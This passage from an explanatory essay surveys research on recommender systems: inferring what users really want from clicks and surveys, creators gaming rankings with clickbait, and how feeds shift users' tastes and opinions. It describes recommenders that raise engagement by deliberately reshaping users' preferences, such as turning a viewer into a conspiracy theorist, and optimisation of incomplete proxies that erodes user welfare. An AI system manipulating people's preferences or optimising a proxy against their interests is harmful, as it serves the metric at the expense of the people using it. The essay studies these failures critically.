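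The philosopher Daniel Hausman endorses purified preferences for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about using them to steer people. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman's distinction is hard to maintain in a feed, because the platform uses whatever it measures to decide what the user sees next.

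Anwar and colleagues defend their recommender, which favours content that enriches people over content that only tempts them, against the charge of paternalism. They argue that every platform picks a self to serve, since ranking by clicks serves the impulsive self, and that picking the reflective self isn't really paternalistic. They suggest letting new users choose between the two kinds of recommender, and predict that users would always choose the one that favours enriching content, because it better serves the goals of the self that is choosing.

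The word "always" is too strong, because the prediction assumes that the reflective self is in charge whenever the question comes up. That is plausible at sign-up but less so at one in the morning, and the workers' snack choices suggest that even a decision about next week depends on the time of day when it is made. If users could switch back at any time, the service would hardly be paternalistic, but it would protect them less than a setting they couldn't easily undo. Such a setting, however, would let a choice made one evening overrule what they want on all later ones. Even so, a user's own choice is better evidence of her wishes than a designer's guess, and the platform could ask again at different times of day to see whether her answer is stable.

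### Why more clicks don't settle it

A platform that decides to serve the reflective self faces what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call an inversion problem, in which the goal depends on a mental state that isn't recorded in the data. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew measures only how long a sound takes to return, and can convert this to a distance because physicists know how fast sound travels through water. Without that knowledge, the crew couldn't work out the distance however many echoes it recorded. Similarly, a platform can use more clicks to predict clicks better, but to infer what a person wanted it also needs an account of how wants lead to clicks.

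Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't get this account from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), they describe a person by a reward function, which scores how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. Both are unknown to an observer, who sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The table applies this to a viewer who watches celebrity gossip every night.

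| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | Picks what she wants most | Watches gossip |
| Anything but gossip | Picks what she wants least | Watches gossip |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Watches gossip |

All three explanations can be extended to match everything she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would never show which one is right. Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that lists her behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to produce any row of the table. A realistic account must also separate her tastes from her biases, so it is probably longer. Another account of nearly the same length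 fits her behaviour equally well by saying that she wants the exact opposite and plans against her own wants.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable language. The conclusion still leaves room for inference. Nobody seriously believes that the viewer picks whatever she hates most, and people rule this out using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These assumptions concern what counts as wanting something or as a lapse, and they can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

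A platform that asks the viewer what she wants still has to assume that her answer, which is also behaviour, reflects her interests better than her clicks do. Each of the methods below depends on an assumption of this kind.

### A complaint button as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built their method around a rare action, pressing Twitter's "See less often" button. They studied notifications that Twitter sent people about tweets its algorithm predicted they might like. In their model, each recipient either values a notification or doesn't, and Twitter can't observe which. Twitter does observe whether she opened it, replied, watched a video, lingered for more than six seconds and so on, as well as whether she pressed "See less often". They use this button as an "anchor" by assuming that nobody presses it on a tweet she values.

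Suppose people press the button on 2% of the opened notifications that they don't value. If they press it on 1% of all opened notifications, half of the opened ones were unwanted. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they replied to, just a tenth of those were unwanted, so a reply is good evidence that they valued the notification. A system can therefore use the button to learn what other actions mean, even though people rarely press it.

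This method also assumes that pressing the button doesn't influence the other actions in the model, which is reasonable because the press usually comes last, and that a press is equally strong evidence whatever the user did beforehand. The 2% can't be observed, so Milli and colleagues estimated their equivalent by comparing random notifications with ones the algorithm had chosen, assuming that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough heuristic that needs care.

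The model was fitted to three days of data from millions of users. With no actions observed, it gives a notification a 50% chance of being valued. This rises to 65% if the user clicked on it in the app, 77% if she watched a video and 93% if she replied. The model also captures an interaction between actions that a weighted sum would miss. A long spell in the app is strong evidence of value if she opened the notification from her phone's home screen (91%), but not if she clicked on it inside the app (64%), because she was already using it.

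The estimates depend heavily on how the model connects the actions. In an earlier version, Milli and colleagues did not account for people's tendency to open a tweet before deciding to complain about it. Clicking then looked like a bad sign, with a 32% chance that the user valued the tweet instead of 65%. They noticed the problem because the results were implausible, so their own expectations about behaviour helped to select the model.

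The 93% for replies is also doubtful because people on X often reply to posts that conflict with their values. Someone in the middle of an argument may want to see the next response, so she doesn't press the button, and the model counts her reply as a sign that she valued the tweet. Someone who can't stop watching may not press it either, and the model then counts the watching as a sign of value. The anchor detects what annoys people at the time better than what they regret later. Milli and colleagues checked whether the estimates made sense, but didn't report whether people were happier with notifications chosen this way.

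### Satisfaction and session length

A short survey after a session could detect the kind of regret that a complaint button misses. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using the answers to check whether engagement is a trustworthy signal on a particular feed, rather than to rank individual items. The platform can keep using engagement data if satisfaction tends to rise with engagement, but should rely on it less if satisfaction tends to fall as engagement rises.

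Their Theorem 5.1 makes this more precise. It uses their model of a session, in which p is moreishness, q is the chance that system 2 wants another item, v is the value of a wanted item and W is the value of the time it takes. The platform observes each session's length and a survey answer that measures the session's utility, perhaps with some error. The aim is to tell whether sessions run long because people are interested or because they can't stop.

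The two feeds in the table both have v = 3 and W = 1, but their values of p and q are swapped, so a system that observes only session lengths can't distinguish them.

| Items in the session | Average utility, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 | Average utility, p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 11.6 |

When p is larger than q, a very long session is mostly driven by system 1. Each further item then adds little benefit and subtracts W from utility, so utility eventually falls as sessions get longer. When q is larger, the extra items are mostly wanted and utility eventually rises. If v is more than 2W, utility rises throughout when q is larger, and may rise at first even when p is larger. If v is less than 2W, utility falls throughout when p is larger. When p and q are equal, about half the items in a long session are wanted, so utility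 rises with length only if v is more than 2W. A platform that saw satisfaction rise and then fall as sessions got longer could therefore conclude that its content was valuable but also very moreish.

A rising line shows only that q is larger than p, and a feed with p = 0.5 still wastes some of its users' time. The theorem also assumes that every session has the same p, q and v. In a survey of a mixed population, people who love the app may have longer and better sessions than everyone else. Satisfaction could then rise with session length across the whole population while falling for each person. Comparing each person's long sessions with their own short ones would avoid this problem.

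Platforms could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. On the feed in the table's middle column, users want two items on average and watch six, which implies a moreishness of 0.8. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against aiming to minimise regretted time. Regretted time would be zero if everyone stopped using the app, and where moreish content is also more valuable, the best feed for a user may still lead to some regretted time.

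Designers can learn from other behaviour without running a survey. If many people leave as soon as a break reminder appears, or if more people turn such reminders on as the platform raises engagement, the platform's content has probably become more moreish. These conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of how reminders affect people.

### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, all researchers at Meta, look at whether people come back. Their paper, *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), starts from the idea that a useful session gives someone a reason to return for a long time, while a merely gripping one draws her back briefly. The platform observes when she visits and what she looks at. Her rate of visiting at any moment is:

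base rate + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here s is the time since a past visit, α₁ is the average number of further visits that visit triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it triggers through utility. Both averages depend on how well the content matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes, which the model has to learn. The rates β₁ and β₂ determine how fast each effect fades, and the assumption that β₁ is larger than β₂ separates the two systems.

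Suppose an evening of gossip and an evening of repair lessons each trigger 0.4 further visits on average. The gossip works through impulse, with β₁ = 2 per day, and the lessons through utility, with β₂ = 0.1 per day. In the next 24 hours, gossip triggers roughly 0.35 visits and lessons 0.04. After that, gossip triggers only another 0.05 and lessons 0.36. A platform that judged content by next-day visits would strongly favour gossip, although both bring people back equally often.

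Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data from this model would reveal both sets of tastes, under conditions they call mild. In simulations, recommending items by estimated utility made users much better off than maximising engagement did. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the simulations don't test whether impulses fade faster than benefits in real users.

Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, although the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that phone habits can last for weeks. The method would count such a habit as utility. It could also miss real utility, because someone who has learned how to mend a puncture may have no need to return. Even so, the approach has a practical advantage over most others. If executives care about retention as much as Cunningham believes, they already want to know what brings people back after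 a month.

### Ratings against choices

Anwar and colleagues use the difference between what people pick and what they say about it afterwards. In their model, every item has an enrichment u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the available option with the highest choice score, and later rates it according to a feedback score:

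choice score = λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v

feedback score = λ_F × u + (1 − λ_F) × v

The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, so enrichment counts for more when people rate something than when they choose it. The next table uses a λ_C of 0.25 and a λ_F of 0.75, which are typical values in the researchers' simulations.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
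| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular-science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Celebrity gossip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A platform that knew both scores and both weights could solve for u and v. In practice it also has to estimate the weights, which requires the assumption about their order. If the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" were swapped, the same data would fit people who choose what enriches them and then rate highly whatever tempted them. Only the assumption rules out this reading, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

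To serve a user well, a system that knows what enriches her also needs to know what she would otherwise do. Suppose her alternative to the app is online gambling, with an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 4.5. If the platform recommends the documentary, which has the best ratings, she ignores it and gambles. Gossip, which gets the most clicks, keeps her on the app but has an enrichment of only 2. She would also choose the popular-science show over gambling, and its enrichment is 5. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, at each step, the item that maximises her expected enrichment given her likely alternatives.

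Sometimes the best policy is to let the user leave. If her alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3, even the documentary would distract her from something better. The platform should offer her something dull enough that she revises instead, or offer nothing. To do this, it would need to know what she would otherwise be doing, which Anwar and colleagues suggest finding out with brief surveys. It would also have to be willing to let her go, and a company that sells advertising has no obvious reason to do that.

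The method beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in simulations with 1,000 invented users. A second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens does not record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated users' choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, and treated the model's estimates as the truth when they compared the algorithms. The test therefore shows that the method does well on realistic film ratings if the model is right, but it provides little evidence that it is.

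### A live test on YouTube Shorts

Google researchers have tried a related approach on a real platform. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the same viewing time means different things for different videos. Fifteen seconds might be all of one clip but only a quarter of another. Ranking by seconds watched favours long videos, while ranking by the proportion watched favours short ones.

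Their model first predicts each reaction from factors that don't depend on whether the video suits the user: the video's length, the circumstances of the session and how readily she generally reacts. It then explains what is left over using three hidden quantities: how much she consumes, how actively she responds, and whether the response is positive or negative. Two viewers who both watch to the end, one pressing like and the other dislike, would score the same on the first two quantities and differ on the third. The model uses surveys and dislikes to determine which direction is positive. The final ranking score leaves out how actively she responds, because a strong reaction could be good or bad.

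The new model predicted likes considerably better than YouTube's existing one, scoring 0.32 instead of 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. In a 14-day experiment on live traffic, it raised YouTube's main measure of "viewer enjoyment" by 2.67%, with no significant change in the measures YouTube monitors for side effects.

This is the only one of these methods with a published online gain, but the gain is hard to interpret because Chang and colleagues don't say how YouTube measures enjoyment. If the measure is built from likes and viewing time, the result mainly shows that the new model is better at increasing those. The score also corrects for a video's length but not for a lack of self-control. It still rewards videos that keep people watching for longer than others of the same length, as a moreish clip would. Two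 weeks is also a short time to detect a habit or regret.

### Who answers, and what happens when the answers count

All these methods except the one based on return visits rely on feedback that few people choose to give. Suppose a platform asks for a rating after one view in a thousand and 2% of people reply. A video with a million views then gets 20 ratings, and most videos get none. The platform can train a model to predict the missing ratings from behaviour, but for most videos it is then relying on engagement data again and using the survey mainly to interpret that data.

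People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 30% of viewers regretted a session. If 1% of them answer a survey about it and 3% of the other viewers do, only 12.5% of the answers will express regret. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that platforms can improve their estimates by modelling who is likely to respond. This works if the platform can predict a person's response rate from something it already knows, such as her age or how often she visits, but much less well if the regret itself stops her from answering.

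A signal's meaning can also change after a platform starts to use it. Milli and colleagues note that watching a video became weaker evidence of interest once Twitter began to play videos automatically. They suggest refitting the model regularly, which should be enough as long as the anchor, "See less often", keeps its meaning. But people who learn that pressing "See less often" shapes their feeds have a reason to press it on tweets they like. The working listener in Shirali's model likewise presses a button to reject songs she would enjoy.

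In the earlier example, a tenth of the notifications that people replied to were unwanted, and people pressed the button on 0.2% of all those they replied to. Suppose they begin to press it on 0.5% of the opened tweets that they value, while the platform still assumes that they never do. The rate rises to 0.65%, and the platform concludes that about a third were unwanted, although nobody's opinion of the tweets has changed. This is a realistic worry, because people in the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues used likes and dislikes far more after reading that the algorithm gave them extra weight.

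Platform staff can distort a measure as well. A team told to increase return visits could send more notifications, which would bring people back whether or not their last session had been worthwhile. Milli and colleagues recommend checking any measure of value against what users say in surveys, and revising it if more people complain or leave after the platform adopts it. The surveys are an independent check only if the platform keeps them out of the ranking system. YouTube's new model is trained on survey answers, so more favourable answers would be weaker evidence that viewers were better off.

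## What changes when creators respond and users' tastes shift?

Most methods for inferring what a user wants assume that the available videos and her tastes are fixed. In Shirali's fixed-preference game, calm music stays available and the listener keeps preferring it. But creators make different videos once they learn what a platform rewards, and a user's tastes may change with what she watches. Either change could undo her efforts to steer the recommender.

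### Why good content comes with clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming, meaning tricks such as sensational headlines that raise engagement but annoy users. The platform ignores items that would drive the user away and recommends the most engaging of the rest. A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator, who pays for the effort either way. In a simple version of the model:

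engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = quality − gaming/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is her utility from an item made with no effort, and γ, which is always below 1, is the cost of gaming relative to quality.

Suppose t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. A creator starts with gaming because it raises engagement with the least effort. Once gaming reaches 1, the user's utility is zero, and more gaming alone would make her leave. The creator must then add a unit of quality for each extra unit of gaming, so an item with gaming of 1.5 has quality of 0.5, and one with gaming of 1.8 has quality of 0.8. The items with the highest quality therefore also have the most gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever users share the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort.

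The next table compares three ranking rules when two creators compete. It gives the equilibrium averages for the item the user sees.

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.52 | 1.51 | 2.03 | 0.003 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under random choice, effort doesn't affect a creator's chances, so no creator makes an effort and the user gets basic items worth 1 to her. Ranking by engagement produces better-made items, but creators compete by adding tricks until she is almost ready to leave. By Theorem 9, engagement ranking is always worse for users than random choice if all users have the same tolerance and α is positive.

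The model also covers viewing sessions, with span in place of quality and moreishness in place of gaming. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform seeking engagement could raise moreishness until the user had nothing to gain from visiting. Here, competition among creators has much the same effect.

When gaming takes more effort, the average quality of what people see falls. In the example, quality is 0.67 if gaming takes no effort and 0.14 if γ is 0.5, because creators put more of their effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. But the user wouldn't benefit in this example. Her utility is about 0.08 when γ is 0.5 and zero when gaming takes no effort, because creators then use any extra quality to make room for more tricks.

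The results are less uniform when users differ in tolerance. With two types of user, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice, depending partly on how far apart their tolerances are. With many widely spaced types, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. This is because engagement ranking makes a creator aim at one type, and an audience that small doesn't justify much investment.

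Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and gaming in survey data on tweets from 1,730 people's feeds. They used the author's anger as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the link because likes are a form of engagement, so a tweet may get many likes because it is angry, even if little work went into it.

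There is better evidence that what people see affects what they post. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Stalinski) reports a field experiment in which a browser extension randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Seeing less of it made people's own posts less toxic. It also reduced the time they spent on these platforms and the number of advertisements they saw, so a platform that hid such content would probably lose money. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that re-ranks a few thousand feeds would miss most of this effect, because creators would still be writing for all the other feeds.

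### Keeping creators' effort up

Creators post repeatedly, and an algorithm takes time to learn whose work is good. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues show in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that when the algorithm learns slowly, creators have less incentive to put in effort, even without clickbait.

Suppose effort e lowers a creator's utility by e², she values each round at 0.9 times the one before, and the algorithm has a learning rate of 0.01. One upload raises her chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most 0.01e. The later rounds have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the effort adds at most 0.09e to her utility. She will never put in more than 0.09, because beyond that she loses more than she gains. Standard algorithms reduce their learning rate over time to avoid overreacting to new data, so the limit on her effort also falls towards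 zero.

Hu and colleagues propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a threshold. With ten creators who share recommendations equally, the threshold can be just under 0.3. At 0.3, effort costs a creator 0.09 a round and recommendations bring in 0.1, leaving a profit of 0.01. A creator who made no effort in one round would save 0.09 but lose all later profits, which together are also worth 0.09. If the threshold were higher, creators would do better to make no effort and accept the ban.

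If the platform gave one creator the whole audience, it could demand effort of nearly 0.95, because a video takes the same effort to make however many people watch it. When users' tastes differ, a more elaborate algorithm sets a separate standard for each creator and sends users to the creator whose standard suits them best. Creators then specialise instead of competing for the same audience, and users benefit from both the extra effort and the closer match.

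These algorithms rely on the platform seeing how good every creator's work is. Hu and colleagues leave open how it could infer this from clicks and likes. Using clicks to enforce the threshold would encourage creators to meet it with clickbait, and permanently banning a creator over a measurement error would be harsh.

Creators may also leave. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, in *Recommender Ecosystems*, give an example with two creators who each need at least four viewers to continue. Five users prefer one creator and three prefer the other. If the platform gives everyone their favourite, the less popular creator quits, and three people have to watch something they like less. If it instead sends that creator one of the five who is nearly indifferent between the two, both creators stay. So a recommender that always shows users their best current match can leave some of them with worse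 matches later.

### How watching can change a taste

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers, or vector, p. Each item has a vector q on the same scales. Her affinity for the item, p · q, is the sum of the products of matching entries. After she watches it, her new tastes are:

p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1

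A user's tastes move towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, and the step size η determines how strongly each item affects them.

Suppose the entries stand for gossip and science, η is 0.5, and a viewer starts at (0.6, 0.8). A pure gossip clip is (1, 0), so her affinity for it is 0.6. Watching it adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her first entry, giving (0.9, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.75, 0.66). A second such clip takes her to (1.12, 0.66), or (0.86, 0.51) after rescaling. She now clearly prefers gossip, though she preferred science at the start. This example uses an unrealistically large step size to make the change visible.

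A recommender can easily satisfy such a user by repeatedly showing her any item she mildly likes. If it keeps showing her gossip, for example, her affinity approaches the maximum of 1, and the total shortfall never exceeds about 0.92 however many clips she watches. If a platform has only a few kinds of item, users with varied tastes drift towards the nearest kind and become more alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

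They suggest instead trying to keep the user's tastes close to where they began. Repeatedly recommending even her favourite item fails unless it matches her tastes exactly. A random mixture of items can succeed, because items on either side of her tastes pull them in opposite directions. The proof assumes that each item affects her less as time goes on and that the catalogue is varied enough. The platform also has to work out what her tastes were at the start while its recommendations are already changing them.

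### When changing the user pays

A recommender that optimises only one step ahead may shift tastes by accident, while one that plans further ahead can increase engagement by shifting them. Suppose the same viewer's watch time for a gossip clip is 6 minutes multiplied by her current affinity for gossip, and for a science clip it is 5 minutes multiplied by her affinity for science. At first, she watches a science clip for 4 minutes and a gossip clip for 3.6. The table gives her cumulative viewing time when the platform shows only one kind of clip.

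| Clips shown | Minutes watched, all science | Minutes watched, all gossip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 13.22 | 13.25 |
| 10 | 48.0 | 54.5 |

A recommender that maximises viewing time over one or two clips shows the user science. Over three or more, it gets more viewing time by turning her into a gossip fan. It doesn't have to be instructed to influence her, because the way her tastes change is one of the patterns that help it predict viewing time.

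The example also makes her true interest ambiguous, because her tastes shift toward whichever feed she watches. By her original tastes, science was the better feed. After ten gossip clips she would say that gossip was better, while ten science clips would have made her even surer about science.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. A system that maximises the sum of these scores will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

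Planning less far ahead rules out slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it can also lead a recommender to ignore long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but erodes trust later, so only a short-sighted system would favour it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, the usual method for planning ahead, remain largely experimental. The incentive to change users is therefore probably weaker on today's platforms than in these models.

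### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It may pay to make her easier to please |
| Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she started with | She can't change her mind, and may end up unhappy |
| Those she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
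| Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still win, and the system is less capable |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All those she could come to have, which must all rate the system at least as good as its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

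Serving her initial preferences can still change her, even though it looks like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The two-self models don't settle the matter, because a feed may have shaped the user's considered judgement as well as her impulses. The options that compare the system with its absence are also hard to apply to a feed, because without the recommender a person might use a chronological feed, switch to another app or go to bed, and each could lead to different tastes.

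Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive answer exists, but are cautiously optimistic. When a friend's wishes change, people can usually still help in ways the friend finds acceptable, and a system might learn to do the same without a general theory. The last option in the table also allows influence, such as a tutor's, that every version of the person agrees is helpful.

### Ignoring recommendations to stay the same

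A user who worries about her opinion drifting could click less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. When she clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her contacts' current opinions and the recommended content. When she doesn't click, the content has no effect and she moves back towards her original opinion. A "reactive" user lowers her probability of clicking whenever she has drifted too far from that original opinion.

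Suppose a user has no contacts, so her own latest opinion replaces theirs in the weighted average that sets her next opinion. The weights are 0.5 on her original opinion, 0.2 on her latest one and 0.3 on the content. Her opinion starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.375. Now suppose she starts by clicking every time but halves her clicking probability whenever her opinion drifts by 0.25 or more. Every click takes her past that limit, so every click halves the probability again. She reaches her tenth click only after about 1,000 recommendations on average, and her opinion returns to 0 in the long run.

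She protects her opinion by more or less giving up the platform. Her utility is λ times the share of recommendations she clicks on, minus (1 − λ) times her final drift. In this example, the reactive strategy is better in the long run only if λ is below about 0.27, so she must care nearly three times as much about drift as about content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that the strategy can also be better over a limited period if she cares enough about drift. But under their rule, her clicking never recovers, even after her opinion has returned to where it was, so a less drastic rule might suit her better.

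Her refusals also don't improve her feed, because the main results assume the platform keeps recommending the same thing. Unlike Shirali's listener, who refuses a song to get a better one, her only reason to refuse is to limit the content's effect on her. If her contacts keep clicking, the content still reaches her through them. She must also remember what she originally thought and notice how far she has moved, which may be hard if the change is gradual. The model treats her original opinion as the one worth protecting, so it can't distinguish unwanted influence from learning.

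### Do real feeds change what people want?

These models assume that content changes people and then work out the consequences, as do simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender with no restriction on influence scored 7.49 by the tastes that simulated users had acquired, but −0.08 by the tastes they started with. A version with a penalty for shifting tastes scored 5.28 and 6.21, so the penalty lowered the first score by much less than it raised the second. But simulated users change in whatever way the researchers specify, so these results don't show how much real people change.

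Behaviour on a platform is also poor evidence that tastes have changed, because a lasting change in behaviour may come from the recommender. Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise in late-night viewing after the sleep reminders to the algorithm learning about interests people already had. Researchers who saw only the viewing records could easily have concluded that people's tastes had changed.

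The best field evidence comes from the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, because they surveyed people's attitudes as well as recording what they did. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. There was no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary of the study that party identity may take longer than seven weeks to change.

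Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions. The algorithm had promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their feeds after it was turned off. This may help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes two in which researchers reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources or to reshared posts, and neither made their attitudes less polarised. If a feed influences people mostly when they first start using it, an experiment that removes part of it years later would miss most of that influence.

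The X result is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it comes from one platform in one summer, and political opinions aren't the same as tastes in content. Someone who sees more posts about crime may come to think crime matters more without wanting a different kind of feed. The experiment also doesn't show that X gained engagement by changing people's minds, as a far-sighted recommender would in theory. Conservative posts may have drawn more reactions at the time, with the shift in opinion as a side effect. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know whether the algorithm would still have promoted those posts if the posts hadn't changed anyone's opinions.

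## What kind of alignment problem is this, and does it extend to chatbots?

In the usual loose sense, an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts in her interests. A recommender can fail to do this because it pursues the wrong objective, because it infers her interests wrongly, or because she has no settled interests for it to serve.

### Three faults in one feed

Suppose a man opens a video app to learn the guitar. The app has lessons and reviews of expensive guitars, and he watches the reviews for longer. A company that earns money for each minute watched has the wrong objective, because it will show him reviews even if it knows that lessons would do him more good.

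Suppose a charity takes over the app and cares only about his welfare. If it judges his welfare by viewing time, it will show him the same reviews. It could instead ask him what he wants, but his answers may depend on what he has already seen. After a month of concert videos he would want to perform, but after a month of campfire songs he would want to play for friends. He would be happy either way, so the charity can't use his answers to decide which videos to show first. Even if he had wanted to perform since childhood and had told the original company so, it would have shown him reviews.

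*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) defines functional misalignment as a mismatch between the behaviour that algorithms predict and the human goals behind it. Lerman argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are quicker, more frequent and more consistent, and that a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from them. Her definition covers both the company and the charity.

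Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on unsettled interests. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, and that even asking a question can influence the answer. In classic experiments, people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers gave its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how a system influences preferences over time, for instance by checking that people endorse the changes on reflection. Someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues found flaws in every rule they considered for making that decision.

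### When an objective leaves something out

An objective can be wrong simply because it is incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only J < L of the attributes, and the machine increases the proxy as far as resources allow.

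Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Two attributes are enough to show the effect. Suppose a user values how absorbing and how good her videos are, and the platform raises only absorption, which it measures by viewing time.

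| Absorption | Quality | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first change in the table lowers quality by 1.6 points and raises absorption by 3.2, which leaves the user better off. The last lowers quality by 6 points and raises absorption by only 2. Viewing time rises throughout, so the platform can't tell from it that the user's utility has started to fall.

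By Theorem 1 in the paper, if the machine's changes eventually settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. This need not be a disaster. Quality ends at zero in the table, and the user still has a utility of 10. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which continued optimisation pushes utility below any level, however low:

- Moving far enough from the current state in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.
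- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition tends to hold when spending more resources on an attribute brings diminishing benefits. The second limits the damage in the table, because quality can't fall below zero. If quality could fall much further, for example to dangerous medical advice, and each fall allowed more absorbing videos, the loss could be far larger. When the conditions hold, the result applies to every incomplete proxy of this kind and every method of optimisation, whether or not users lack self-control.

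The theorem describes what happens eventually but doesn't predict when the decline will begin. Netflix's improvements, which raised viewing time and thumbs-ups together, may belong to the stage when both the proxy and utility are still rising.

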